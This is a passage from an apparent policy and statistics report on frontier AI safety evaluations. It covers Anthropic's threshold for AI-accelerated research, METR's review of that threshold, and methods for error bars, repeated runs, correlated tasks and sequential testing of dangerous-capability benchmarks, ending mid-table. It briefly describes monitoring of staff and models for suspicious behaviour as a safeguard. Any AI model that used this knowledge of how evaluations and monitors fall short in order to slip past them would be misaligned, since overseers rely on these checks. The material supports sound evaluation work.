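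The model also assumes that progress doesn't depend on how dangerous the systems have become. This assumption fails if the dangerous ability is AI research, because a system that is better at it may also speed up the development of the next one.

### The AI research threshold

Developers have an advantage in testing for this ability. Outsiders may be better than the testers at elicitation in other areas, but Google points out that they are unlikely to put significantly more effort into AI research than Google does. Google may therefore use its own rate of progress as evidence. The allowance in the rule above for better elicitation by outsiders can be small. However, a company's rate of progress is much harder to measure than a test score.

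On 10 February 2026, two weeks before it replaced its old policy, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold then in force, the ability to fully automate entry-level AI research. But it added that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder and took more subjective judgement than it would like. It published a sabotage risk report for Opus 4.6 anyway, because it had promised one for every frontier model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5.

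In a May review, METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, found that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the model. METR thought the survey gave little evidence about the overall risk because of its sample size, its wording and the known difficulty of getting calibrated answers to such questions.

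Anthropic says it met the newer threshold in November, which requires that the pace of AI progress has doubled and that automation is plausibly a substantial cause. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) gives the detailed conditions. Anthropic must compare the pace both with what it would expect without much help from AI and with the fastest sustained pace it has seen without such help. Further acceleration must also seem likely if the trend continues.

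Doubling the pace of AI progress is much more demanding than doubling the productivity of researchers. Cotra (2026) gives a rough calculation in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Capabilities depend on both training compute and better algorithms, so if the growth of compute doesn't change, algorithms have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast to double the overall pace. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and compute for experiments. If these matter equally, the speed-up in labour has to be the square of the speed-up in algorithms, or roughly four to nine times. Cotra raises this to about ten because ideas get harder to find.

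On the same assumptions, researchers who work twice as fast would improve algorithms only about 1.4 times as fast. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, estimated in July that coding agents alone had more than doubled the effective output of Anthropic's researchers, based on an eightfold rise in the code they merged each day. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagreed. Even if the estimate is right, it doesn't show that Anthropic had met the threshold.

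### What METR measured

METR spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, interviewing about 15 employees and studying internal data, including benchmark scores for unreleased models. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that most of the METR team thought Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 times or 3 times.

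The main public evidence is an index that combines results from many benchmarks. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores on it have risen at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 that covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR changed its assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well. Adding other companies' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. METR suggests that the lower figure may arise because the index understated Anthropic's earlier models, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than others do (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026).

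Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that including unreleased models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9. An outsider who can see only public releases will tend to notice an acceleration late, however often they test.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. Its subjective guess was that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October, though other factors probably played a large part in late 2025. If the pace has doubled, AI would have added about 80% of the original pace, which is easily "substantial". The baseline is a bigger source of doubt, because Brinsa mentions that Anthropic had a relatively slow stretch before late 2025, which could make the later increase look larger than it is. One of the policy's comparisons is the fastest sustained pace without much AI help, so a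 doubling by METR's measure might fall short of a doubling by Anthropic's.

Careful readers disagreed about whether Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but not on this project, thought it had. In August, Anthropic had publicly put the acceleration at less than a factor of 2, while METR calculated 1.97 from figures in Anthropic's private report. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) calls it plausible that the models of 15 July had already crossed the threshold, although it agrees that the risk of catastrophe from them was low. According to Zinner, most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking that the models had not crossed it by that date.

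### Acting on a forecast

On 10 November, Anthropic announced in an amendment to its stock market listing prospectus that it had met the threshold. It based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, rather than on observations of current models. A day earlier, in a safety report on Claude Mythos 5.2, its newest released model, it had judged with some uncertainty that the model did not meet the threshold. The two statements are compatible because the policy allows Anthropic to declare a crossing if it either observes or expects a doubling.

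The main argument for counting expectations is that measurements lag. Suppose the pace of progress doubles overnight and a company measures it over the previous twelve months. After six months, the measured speed-up will be only 1.5 times. It will reach 2 after a full year, when the company will have made two years of progress at the old pace. A shorter window would react faster but would be noisier, especially with only a few new models to measure. In an earlier amendment, on 2 November, Anthropic acknowledged that it had previously failed to identify a significant acceleration until after it had happened.

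A developer who sets an alert threshold is also acting on a forecast, since 18 of the 28 points in the invented example's margin are predicted growth. But an outsider can look at the score of 52, ask where the 3 points a month came from, and redo the calculation with 6. Nobody outside can do that with Anthropic's announcement. Zinner observes that the filing doesn't specify which future models the company has in mind, how much acceleration it expects or when. METR saw forecasts for future models, but Anthropic's redactions kept it from sharing them. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that the company removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers go faster.

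Publishing more would answer only part of the objection. Other testers can rerun a test today, but they have to wait to check a forecast, and later events may not show whether it was right. If a company slows down because it expects a dangerous acceleration, and the acceleration never comes, nobody will know whether the forecast was wrong. Forecasts in this area have also missed badly. Mowshowitz cites one experienced forecaster who had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. That forecast was too low, so it is a reason to distrust reassuring forecasts at least as much as alarming ones.

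For this threshold, though, the alternative to a forecast is a measurement that can range from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the analysis. Waiting for that range to narrow could take many months, and Anthropic's benchmarks are becoming less informative as its models approach the maximum scores. So it seems right to let a forecast trigger precautions, particularly ones that do little harm if the forecast is wrong. Anthropic's plans at this threshold include recording critical AI development work and using AI to look for suspicious behaviour by both staff and models, which would be worth having at a speed-up of 1.7. A forecast that progress is about to slow would be a much worse reason to remove those precautions, because the company would find out late if it were wrong.

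A company could make its forecasts easier to check by stating them as numbers with dates, such as a 70% chance that its index will rise at twice the baseline rate over the next twelve months. If it considers the forecasts too sensitive to publish, it could give them to an evaluator such as METR, which could later report how accurate they were without revealing them.

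## How many tasks and repeated runs one test needs

The alarm in the example above allowed 5 points for measurement error. If chance is the only source of error, a test needs about 385 unrelated questions for a score near 50% to fall within 5 points of the true value 95% of the time. With 100 questions, the margin is about 10 points. Many tests of dangerous capabilities have only tens of tasks or a few hundred, since experts have to write and check each one.

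### Two sources of chance

Suppose a model answers 50 of 100 laboratory questions correctly. That score depends partly on which questions the testers happened to write and partly on the run, because language models generate text with some randomness.

How much the choice of questions matters depends on what the tester wants to know. *New Report*, published by the US standards agency NIST in February 2026, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, a model's performance on one fixed set of questions, from generalized accuracy, its performance on the wider set of similar questions. Variation between runs makes both measures uncertain, but the choice of questions adds uncertainty only to generalized accuracy. Safety testers nearly always want generalized accuracy, because an attacker's problems won't be the ones on the test.

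Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, put the two into one formula. For a test with n unrelated questions and K runs on each:

variance of the score = (question variance + run variance / K) / n

Question variance is how much the model's chance of success differs between questions, and run variance is how much its results on the same question differ between runs. The square root of the whole expression is the standard error, the typical size of the error in the score. If the model attempts each question once and each answer is marked right or wrong, the standard error simplifies to √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the share correct and n is the number of questions. A score of 50 out of 100 has a standard error of 5 percentage points.

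The usual 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score, so here it is about 40% to 60%. If testers repeated the exercise many times with new questions, about 95% of these intervals should contain the model's true rate, but fewer do when the tests are small. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) simulated tens of thousands of tests with known true rates. They found that the interval contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time with 100 questions, and less often with fewer questions.

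The usual formula fails when the success rate is near 0% or 100%. The security company Irregular gave Astra ten long attack scenarios, and OpenAI reports that Astra solved nine of them at least once. For that result, the formula gives an interval of 71% to 109%. If Astra had solved all ten, the formula would have given 100% with no uncertainty.

Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval, which avoids both problems by moving the centre towards 50%, more strongly when there are few questions:

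centre = (p + z²/2n) / (1 + z²/n)

half-width = z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²) / (1 + z²/n)

With z set to 1.96 for a 95% interval, a score of nine out of ten gives a range of about 60% to 98%, which is wide but stays below 100%. A simple Bayesian interval, which initially treats every true rate as equally likely, performed about as well in the simulations. Bootstrapping, which estimates the error by repeatedly resampling the test's own results, did poorly on small tests. In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, Arawjo (2026) also advises against bootstrapping for tests with fewer than 100 items. Arawjo built a statistics tool that reports nothing for tests with fewer than 15 items, so it would not give any interval for ten scenarios.

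### Astra and the 54% threshold

ProtocolQA is one of the tests OpenAI uses for the High threshold in biology. Each of its 108 questions presents a published laboratory protocol with a serious error added, describes the failed result and asks how to fix the procedure. OpenAI gave the test to 19 scientists with PhDs and set the indicative threshold at their 80th percentile, which was 54%. Astra scored 41.36%, or 45.37% with refusals counted as successes.

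The second figure equals 49 correct answers out of 108. If we treat these as single runs on 108 unrelated questions, the Wilson interval is about 36% to 55%. That interval includes the threshold, even though Astra scored almost 9 points below it.

A tester could also run a one-sided test, which checks only whether the true rate is below 54% and accepts a 5% chance of wrongly concluding that it is. The same 49 answers pass this test, because the one-sided upper limit is about 53%. Both conventions are reasonable, so a tester who chooses between them after seeing the score can get either result. The choice mattered little here, because Astra was above the indicative threshold on the other three tests for High and OpenAI treated it as High.

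How many questions would have been enough? Suppose a model's true rate is 60%, and the tester wants an 80% chance of showing that it is above 54% (this chance is the test's power) with a one-sided 5% test. The number of questions is:

n = (1.645 × √(0.54 × 0.46) + 0.842 × √(0.60 × 0.40))² / 0.06² ≈ 420

With only 108 questions, a model has to score about 62% to be convincingly above the 54% threshold. A model with a true rate of 60% would reach that score roughly one time in three. Ruling out a crossing by a model 6 points below the threshold takes about as many questions as detecting one by a model 6 points above it.

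The number of questions needed grows with the inverse square of the gap. Under the same conditions, a 3-point gap takes about 1,700 questions, a 10-point gap 150, and a 20-point gap about 35. A developer therefore doesn't need a huge test for a model far from the threshold. On a set of 322 virology questions, Astra scored 55.78% against a threshold of 31%. The 95% interval is about 50% to 61%, so sampling error doesn't seriously undermine that result.

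These calculations treat 54% as exact, but it comes from only 19 people. The 80th percentile of a group that size is roughly the fourth-best score, which would have been different with another 19 scientists. If the 19 are a random sample of such scientists, a 96% confidence interval for the true 80th percentile, based on the binomial distribution, runs from the eighth-best score to the best. Those two scores could easily be 20 percentage points apart.

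Suppose the experts' scores were roughly bell-shaped with a standard deviation of 15 points (an invented figure). The threshold would then have a standard error of about 4.9 points, slightly more than the 4.8 points for Astra's score, and the gap between them would have a standard error of 6.9 points. If Astra's true rate were exactly at the threshold, a gap of 8.6 points or more in that direction would arise by chance about one time in ten, so the gap no longer passes the one-sided test.

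This somewhat overstates the uncertainty if Astra and the scientists found the same questions hard, because an unusually hard set would have lowered both scores. Writing more questions would still do little to reduce the error that comes from having few experts. OpenAI would need about 76 experts to halve that error. Its threshold for TroubleshootingBench, another test of laboratory troubleshooting, is based on only 12.

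### Why more runs cannot make up for too few tasks

Running a test again is usually much easier than writing new tasks for it. But in Miller's formula, the number of runs per task (K) divides only the variance between runs of the same task, while the number of tasks (n) divides the total variance. More runs therefore can't reduce the error below a limit set by the number of tasks and how much scores vary between them.

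Miller works through a case in which a model's chance of success is spread evenly across the questions, from 0% on the hardest to 100% on the easiest. The question variance is then 1/12 and the run variance 1/6. The table applies these values to a test with 108 questions and compares repeating those questions with adding new ones, for the same total number of answers.

| Runs per question | Total answers | Standard error with 108 questions | Standard error if every answer came from a new question |
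|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 108 | 4.8 points | 4.8 points |
| 2 | 216 | 3.9 points | 3.4 points |
| 4 | 432 | 3.4 points | 2.4 points |
| 6 | 648 | 3.2 points | 2.0 points |
| Unlimited | Unlimited | 2.8 points | Approaches 0 |

Running 108 questions four times gives the same precision as running 216 questions once, but requires twice as many answers. Rerunning the same 108 questions, however many times, cannot reduce the error below 2.8 points.

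This matters for Astra's ProtocolQA result, because 41.36% is not a whole number of questions out of 108. It equals 134 out of 324, which would fit three runs per question, and OpenAI took three samples per question in another test in the same report. If OpenAI did the same here, and Astra's chances of success were spread across questions as in Miller's example, the interval around 45.37% would shrink to about 38% to 52%, which excludes the threshold. But if Astra gets each question either right every time or wrong every time, the extra runs add no information and the interval is still 36% to 55%. Results for each question would show which case is closer to the truth. An analyst who treated the 324 answers as separate questions would get 40% to 51% in both cases, which would be far too narrow in the second.

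In an example from NIST, a group of models averaged about 83% on each of two sets of reasoning problems, but the balance between the two variances differed. On problems that use small tables of data, the models' results varied more between questions, and less between runs of the same question, than on problems about whether arguments are logically valid. More questions would therefore help more with the table problems, and more runs would help more with the logic problems.

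Miller advises against trying to remove the run variance by lowering the model's temperature, the setting that controls how randomly it chooses words. At a temperature of zero, a model that was right 60% of the time on a true-or-false question is always right, and one that was right 40% of the time is always wrong. In the evenly spread case, the run variance disappears but the question variance triples, from 1/12 to 1/4. The total variance for a single run is unchanged, and the tester can no longer reduce it by repeating the test. Lowering the temperature may also change the score itself.

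Repeated runs still make sense when tasks are expensive. For a fixed budget, the most efficient number of runs is:

K = √((run variance / question variance) × (cost of a new task / cost of one run))

If a cybersecurity task costs $2,000 to write and $100 per run (both figures are invented), and the variance between runs of the same task is twice the variance between tasks' average scores, about six runs per task gives the most precise estimate for a given budget. If the developer already has a large bank of unused tasks, it should usually run as many of them as possible, once each.

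Extra runs help more when testers compare two models on the same questions, as they do in the first stage of screening. The comparison uses the difference on each question, so much of the variation in difficulty cancels out and run variance makes up more of what remains. In one of Miller's examples, with 198 questions, going from one run to ten cuts the smallest difference the test can reliably detect from 13.2 points to 7.5. Detecting small differences still takes many questions. In another example, reliably detecting a gap of 3 points takes about 970, even with no run variance.

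A large difference between models can show up on very few tasks. OpenAI's Sandbox Bench tests whether a model can find and exploit flaws in software such as file parsers and network proxies. Astra broke 10 of the 22 targets, while its predecessor broke one. If the two models were equally capable, a gap this large would arise about 1% of the time or less.

### Related questions

All these calculations assume that the questions are unrelated. TroubleshootingBench has 156 questions, three based on each of 52 laboratory protocols. A model that knows one technique well may get all three right, so testers learn less from the second and third than they would from a question about a new protocol.

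The standard correction is the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here m is the number of questions from each source, and ρ (rho) is the correlation between results on questions from the same source. Dividing the number of questions by the design effect gives the number of unrelated questions that would be equally informative. If ρ were 0.3 for TroubleshootingBench, the design effect would be 1.6, and the 156 questions would be as informative as about 98 unrelated ones. Even if the three questions on each protocol were effectively copies, leaving 52 distinct questions, Astra's refusal-adjusted score of 63.46% would have an interval of about 50% to 75%, still far above the threshold of 36.4%.

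The correction can be much larger when many tasks share a source. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) measured this effect on school mathematics problems generated from templates. Scores on sets of 100 problems had a standard deviation of 2.7 points across draws when the problems came from 100 templates, and 9.2 points when they came from only 10. Ordinary 95% intervals stayed the same width and contained the true score only about half the time.

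The correlation in that experiment was about 0.74, because variants of one template are very alike. For programming tasks from the same software project, Qiu found a typical value of only about 0.04. SRE-Bench, one of OpenAI's cybersecurity tests for Astra, has 262 programs to reverse-engineer, all derived from 19 originals, or about 14 versions of each. At a correlation of 0.04, the 262 programs would give as much information as about 180 unrelated tasks, and at 0.74, only about 25. Neither correlation comes from SRE-Bench, but the range shows that the number of tasks alone is a poor measure of how much information a test gives.

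Testers can estimate the correction from their existing results. Miller recommends clustered standard errors, which add a term for results that rise and fall together within a group. On a reading test with many questions per passage, Miller found that these were about three times as large as ordinary standard errors. Such estimates work badly when there are few groups. When Qiu drew 40 programming tasks from two projects, intervals made by resampling whole projects contained the true value 53% of the time. With one project they never did, because there was no other project to compare it with.

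Qiu proposes taking the correlation from earlier models. Results from ten randomly chosen AI systems predicted the extra spread to within 3% for a typical system among 119 others, provided the tasks came from at least two projects. This suits a developer that screens successive checkpoints with the same tests. However, the correlation varied between systems, so the developer should check it again once the new results are in.

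More elaborate tests have several levels of grouping, such as runs within tasks and tasks within types of attack. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025), from the UK's AI Security Institute, offers a way to analyze all the levels together. It uses a hierarchical Bayesian model, in which the estimate for a group with little data draws partly on data from the other groups. A follow-up, *Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation*, found that methods which ignore the grouping can produce differences between AI models that aren't real. NIST recommends a closely related kind of statistical model, but acknowledges that it depends on more assumptions than a simple average. These statistical models use scarce data better, but they don't make up for having too few groups, such as when a developer's tasks come from only three sources.

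### How often, or whether at all

A score of 45% estimates a rate, but some capability thresholds depend more on whether a model can do something at all, and then one success may be enough. A model that finds an unknown flaw in a well-protected browser and builds a working attack from it has shown that it can, without being tested on 400 more browsers. But the success has to be genuine. In OpenAI's browser test, Astra's first working attack took 29 hours, and experts then found that the version it had attacked lacked some of the protections in the released product. They had Astra adapt the attack to the official release, which took another 12 hours.

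One success shows very little about reliability. The Wilson interval for one success in one try runs from 21% to 100%. One success also doesn't establish a capability if a model can pass the task by luck, as with a single multiple-choice question.

Best-of-k scoring, also called pass@k, is a compromise between the two kinds of claim. Testers give the model k attempts at each task and count the task as solved if any attempt succeeds. If each attempt has an independent chance p of success, the chance of at least one success is:

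1 − (1 − p)^k

A model that succeeds 20% of the time would therefore solve a task 67% of the time with five attempts. Testers who have run more than k attempts can use all of them in the estimate. For a model that succeeded in 2 of 10 attempts, 56 of the 252 ways to choose 5 attempts contain no success, so the best-of-5 estimate is 1 − 56/252, or 78%. This is higher than 67% because the simple formula gives too low a result on average when it uses an estimated success rate. Qiu uses the counting method, which Chen and colleagues introduced in 2021.

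Two models with the same average success rate can have different best-of-k scores. On Irregular's ten scenarios, Astra's average was 59%, but it solved 90% of them at least once. A model that always solved six scenarios and never solved the other four would have a similar average, but more attempts wouldn't raise its score above 60%. Publishing both figures, along with k, is therefore useful. It also isn't fair to compare a best-of-5 score with an indicative threshold based on single attempts.

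Best-of-k is most realistic when an attacker can quickly tell which attempt worked. A cybercriminal often finds out within seconds whether an exploit has run. A novice with five different laboratory protocols may need weeks to find out which one is right, so the single-attempt rate seems more relevant in biology. Extra attempts also don't remove the need for more tasks. Qiu's correction for related questions made the intervals nearly accurate for single attempts, but for best-of-16 scores on the most concentrated sets, the corrected 95% intervals contained the true value only 76% of the time.

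*Don't Pass@k* (2025) proposes replacing these scores with Bayesian estimates of the underlying success rate, which ranked models more stably with fewer samples on mathematics competitions. Its protocol keeps adding samples until the interval around the estimate is narrow enough. Testers who do this need a method designed for sequential sampling. *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Hsu and Shekhar, 2026) points out that an ordinary interval can lose its guarantee when the results determine when to stop.

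### What a run of failures can rule out

Irregular also gave Astra seven "Elite" challenges, and it solved none of them. If each challenge is an independent try with the same chance p of success, the chance of failing all n is (1 − p)^n. The largest p that would still produce n failures at least 5% of the time is the 95% upper limit:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

After seven failures, the limit is 35%, so Astra might still be able to solve about a third of such challenges. The limit is 26% after 10 failures, 9.5% after 30 and 3% after 100. For a large number of failures, n, it is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3.

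The formula requires independent tries. If Irregular had run each of the seven Elite challenges ten times and Astra had failed every run, the formula would give 4% for the 70 failures. But Astra might fail the same seven challenges every time and still be able to solve an eighth, so the upper limit on the share of such challenges it can solve would still be 35%.

Repeated runs do count as separate tries if the claim concerns one particular target and each attempt starts afresh. Even then, the upper limit on the success rate may be less reassuring than it looks, because an attacker can also try repeatedly. After 100 failures, the limit is about 3% per try, and at that rate an attacker who makes 100 tries has a 95% chance of at least one success. The same holds for any number of failures n if the attacker also makes n tries, because the limit is defined as the success rate at which n tries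 would all fail only 5% of the time.

To rule out a danger from persistent attackers, testers therefore have to make far more attempts than they expect an attacker to make. Suppose they want to show that someone with 10 tries would succeed less than 10% of the time. The success rate per try must then be below about 1.05%, and testers need about 285 straight failures to show that with 95% confidence. For an attacker with 100 tries, they need more than 2,800.

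## What repeated testing does to the error rate

The margins and limits in the last section apply to one test of one model, scored once at the end. But developers usually look at scores while a test is running, test a series of checkpoints, and run several tests for each danger. This creates more opportunities for a score to cross a threshold by chance, so the overall false alarm rate can be much higher than that of any single test.

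### Checking results as they arrive

Suppose a tester plans to ask a model 100 questions and call a crossing if its score is significantly above the indicative threshold, using a test with a 5% false alarm rate. The tester instead checks after every 20 questions and stops at the first significant result. Some models will then be recorded as crossing the threshold because of a lucky start, even though their scores would no longer have been significantly above it by question 100.

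*Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules* (Pocock, 1978) gives false alarm rates for medical trials that compare two equally good treatments. A 5% test checked at two evenly spaced points has a false alarm rate of 8%. The rate rises to 14% with five checks, 19% with ten and 37% with a hundred. Someone who could keep checking forever would be certain to find a "significant" difference.

These figures describe false alarms because the trials stop when an effect appears. A developer that wants to release a model has more reason to stop when the model looks safe. If it ends the test at the first score significantly below the threshold, repeated testing raises the miss rate instead.

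The remedy is to require stronger evidence at every look. Testing at the 1.58% level on each of five looks brings the overall error rate back to 5%, and with ten looks the level must be 1.06%. Pocock illustrates this with a lymphoma trial in which 31 of 59 patients responded to one drug combination and 23 of 67 to another. The difference had a p-value of about 4%, which would have been significant in a single test but was above the 1.58% threshold for the last of five planned looks.

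The correction works only if testers fix the number of looks in advance. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guideline for reporting medical trials, says this plan belongs in the trial protocol. It gives a false alarm rate of about 19% for five looks, but Pocock gives that figure for ten. Medicine was slow to adopt the idea. *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis* (Gluud and Thorlund, 2025) describes a two-page note that gave doctors a simple table of corrected significance levels in 1974. American and European regulators endorsed sequential designs only in 1998.

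### Many checkpoints and several tests

Suppose a developer screens 20 checkpoints in a year, and none has crossed the threshold. If each test has an independent 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm that year is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%.

Some developers also keep the highest score from any checkpoint. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 says that the company's final assessment included scores from every checkpoint it tested, and that many of its dangerous-capability results come from whichever checkpoint scored highest. The company called this conservative, since some checkpoints did better in biology and others in cybersecurity. OpenAI did something similar on a smaller scale with Astra. In a test of predicting how mutations affect a human protein, Astra scored 0.40 and a helpful-only version scored 0.35, and OpenAI's results table gives the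 higher figure. Both scores were below the indicative threshold of 0.60, so choosing the higher one did not affect whether the model crossed it.

The highest of several scores is usually too high. Suppose ten checkpoints with exactly the same ability each answer the same 100 questions once. In Miller's example, where the chance of success is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across questions, variation between runs alone gives each score a standard error of about 4.1 points. The highest of ten random draws from a bell curve is, on average, 1.54 standard errors above the mean, so the top-scoring checkpoint will appear about 6 points better than it is. Four runs per question would cut this to about 3 points. Extra runs help here because the checkpoints all answer the same questions, so their scores differ only through variation between runs.

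If the checkpoints really differ in ability, the highest score may be the most relevant, since it shows what the training run can produce. A developer can check by testing the top scorer again, ideally on new questions. Its score will tend to drop if the first result was lucky, but should stay above the others if the checkpoint is more capable. Selecting the top scorer doesn't inflate the second score, as long as the developer doesn't then keep the higher of the two.

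Running several tests and acting on any positive also raises the false alarm rate. Four independent tests, each with a 5% false alarm rate, have a combined rate of 1 − 0.95^4, or about 18.5%. The simplest fix, the Bonferroni correction, divides the permitted false alarm rate by the number of tests. Each of the four tests is then allowed a 1.25% rate, which keeps the combined rate at or below 5% even if the tests are not independent.

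These problems compound. A tester who runs four independent tests and checks each one at five points, without correcting for the number of tests or the repeated checks, has a false alarm rate of about 45%.

### Wald's sequential test

Correcting for a fixed number of looks at the data is awkward when each attempt is expensive and the tester wants to stop as soon as the answer is clear. The statistician Abraham Wald solved a version of this problem in the 1940s with his sequential probability ratio test, which manufacturers used to check the quality of wartime production. The test compares two specific possibilities and updates the evidence after every observation.

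Suppose a cybersecurity tester wants to know whether a model solves 20% or 50% of a certain kind of task, and accepts a 5% chance of error in either direction. A success is 2.5 times as probable at a solve rate of 50% as at 20% (0.5/0.2). A failure is only 0.625 times as probable (0.5/0.8). Multiplying these numbers together as the results come in gives the likelihood ratio, which measures how strongly all the results so far favour 50% over 20%. It is easier to add their natural logarithms:

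- each success adds 0.916 to a running total
- each failure subtracts 0.470
- at +2.944 the tester stops and concludes 50%, and at −2.944 the tester stops and concludes 20%

The limit of 2.944 is the natural logarithm of 19, which is 0.95/0.05. Four straight successes are enough for a decision because they bring the total to 3.67. Seven straight failures are also enough because they bring it to −3.29. Mixed results take longer. A model that succeeds, fails, succeeds twice, fails, and then succeeds twice more reaches 3.64 on the seventh attempt.

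A fixed-size test needs about 25 attempts to get roughly the same error rates as the sequential test. Wald's approximation gives the sequential test an average of 12 attempts if the true rate is 50% and 14 if it is 20%. The real averages are slightly higher because the total usually overshoots the limit.

*AgentAssay* (2026), a paper on testing AI agents, works through a similar case, testing whether an agent's success rate has fallen from 90% to 80%. A fixed test needs about 109 trials, while Wald's test needs about 52 on average if the rate is still 90%. If the rate has fallen to 80%, the paper gives an average of 34, but Wald's formula gives about 54, so Wald's test needs roughly half as many trials as the fixed test in both cases.

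The test is less useful when the true rate lies between the two rates being compared. In the example above, with a true rate of 34%, the test would still end after about 20 attempts on average, but some runs would be much longer, and the verdict would be close to a coin toss. *Trial Sequential Analysis in systematic reviews with meta-analysis* overstates the problem by saying that the test would continue forever. A sensible tester sets a maximum number of attempts and records "undecided" if the total reaches neither limit by then.

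Wald's test also doesn't estimate the solve rate. Astra's seven failures on Irregular's Elite challenges would have been just enough to end this test in favour of a 20% solve rate, even though they are compatible with rates up to about 35%.

### Evidence as winnings

The tester has to choose the two rates before seeing any results. This condition is easy to violate. In *Sequential Anytime Valid Tests for Efficient Inference-Time Alignment*, Singh and Chowdhury (2026) wanted to stop sampling a model's answers to a question once one answer was clearly the most common. They could apply Wald's test to the leading answer, but which answer leads can change as samples arrive, and they were estimating the two rates from the same samples. The test therefore lost its error guarantee, although it worked well in practice.

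They replaced it with a test that remains valid whenever the tester stops. Such a test can be understood as a bet. Suppose a sceptic claims that a model's solve rate is at most 20%. A tester starts with $1 and, before each attempt, bets part of the money that the model will succeed. The sceptic offers odds of 4 to 1, which are fair if the rate is exactly 20%. If the sceptic is right, no betting strategy makes money on average, and the chance that the tester's $1 ever grows to $20 is at most 1 in 20. So a tester who reaches $20 can reject the sceptic's claim with a false alarm rate of at most 5%, no matter how often they checked the balance or when they stopped.

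If the tester stakes 37.5% of the money each time, a success multiplies the money by 2.5 and a failure by 0.625, the same multipliers as in Wald's test. Four straight successes turn $1 into about $39. But the tester can now change the stake at any time, as long as they choose it before seeing the next result. Betting badly slows the test down but doesn't make false alarms more likely. A second bet, against the claim that the rate is at least 50%, can provide the evidence for clearing the model.

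This freedom can make a test less likely to detect a real effect. In an example from *Predicting fixed-sample test decisions enables anytime-valid inference* (Holmes and Walker, 2026), an ordinary fixed-size test detected a real effect 90% of the time, while a betting-type test with almost the same maximum sample detected it only 44% of the time. The paper's alternative keeps the ordinary test but calculates, as data arrive, how likely it is to end in a positive result even if the remaining data contain no real effect. Testing stops once that probability is high enough. This method detected the effect 91% of the time with a maximum sample about 2% larger, and typically saved about a quarter of the observations when the effect was real. The tester must set a maximum sample in advance, which a developer with a limited budget has to do anyway.

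### Sequential tests of language models

Several papers from 2026 apply these ideas to AI benchmarks. *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing* (Arviv, Greenewald and colleagues, 2026) used Pocock's method on existing results from 206 models that handle both images and text. Stopping when the margin of error reached 2.5 points saved 80% of the cost of the full benchmark, while stopping at 1.5 points saved only about half.

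One of the experiments resembles a screening test. It dropped any model that was scoring below 60 and measured the rest to within 2 points. This used 30% of the full budget, against 50% without the cut-off, and removed 86 models early. The savings were smaller when deciding whether one strong model beat another by at least 2 points, which took 63% of the examples on average. Pairs less than 1.2 points apart typically needed the whole benchmark. The experiments did not correct for comparing many models at once, so they address repeated looks at the results but not the testing of many checkpoints.

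Pilditch (2026), in *Knowing When to Stop*, tested a Bayesian method at the UK's AI Security Institute. The method ends testing once the interval around a score is narrow enough, which was set at 5 points from end to end. Pilditch ran nine experiments on mathematics, science, general knowledge and writing, each with about 2,000 planned trials, and calculated when the method would have stopped. Stopping then would have cut 57% to 97% of the trials and changed the scores by an average of 0.6 points out of 100. Much of the saving came from the design, which repeated each of about 200 questions ten times, so a test with fewer repeats would probably save less.

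The method guarantees a narrow interval but not a fixed false alarm rate. In one of Pilditch's simulations, intervals that should have contained the true value 94% of the time did so only about 80% of the time. Pilditch also worried about stopping before a rare success appears, which is a danger when testing for harmful abilities. When a model succeeds on less than 1% of attempts, the method therefore treats the interval as five times its actual width and continues testing for longer. None of the nine main experiments triggered this rule, because even the weakest model scored about 5%, so Pilditch checked it separately.

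Hsu and Shekhar use earlier models' results to predict which questions will be most informative about a new model. On synthetic data, choosing questions at random sometimes did better than their more elaborate rules. *Are We Testing Too Much?*, a 2026 survey of ways to shorten benchmarks, notes that the savings from early stopping depend on how hard the decision is.

None of these experiments used a dangerous-capability test, and it isn't clear that the 80% savings would carry over to one. ProtocolQA has too few questions to distinguish a model's score from a threshold 6 points away, so testing could stop early only if the score were far from the threshold. Sequential testing looks more promising for long cybersecurity tasks, where one attempt can take more than a day and stopping after 7 attempts instead of 25 would save a lot of time.

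### Any positive, all positive or a majority

When a developer runs several tests at the same stage, it needs a rule for combining the results into one verdict. The table compares three rules for four tests that each have a 5% false alarm rate and 80% sensitivity. In the correlated columns, all four tests give the same result half the time and independent results otherwise, so the correlation between any two tests is 0.5.

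| Call a crossing if | False alarms, independent tests | False alarms, correlated tests | Misses, independent tests | Misses, correlated tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any test is positive | 18.5% | 11.8% | 0.2% | 10.1% |
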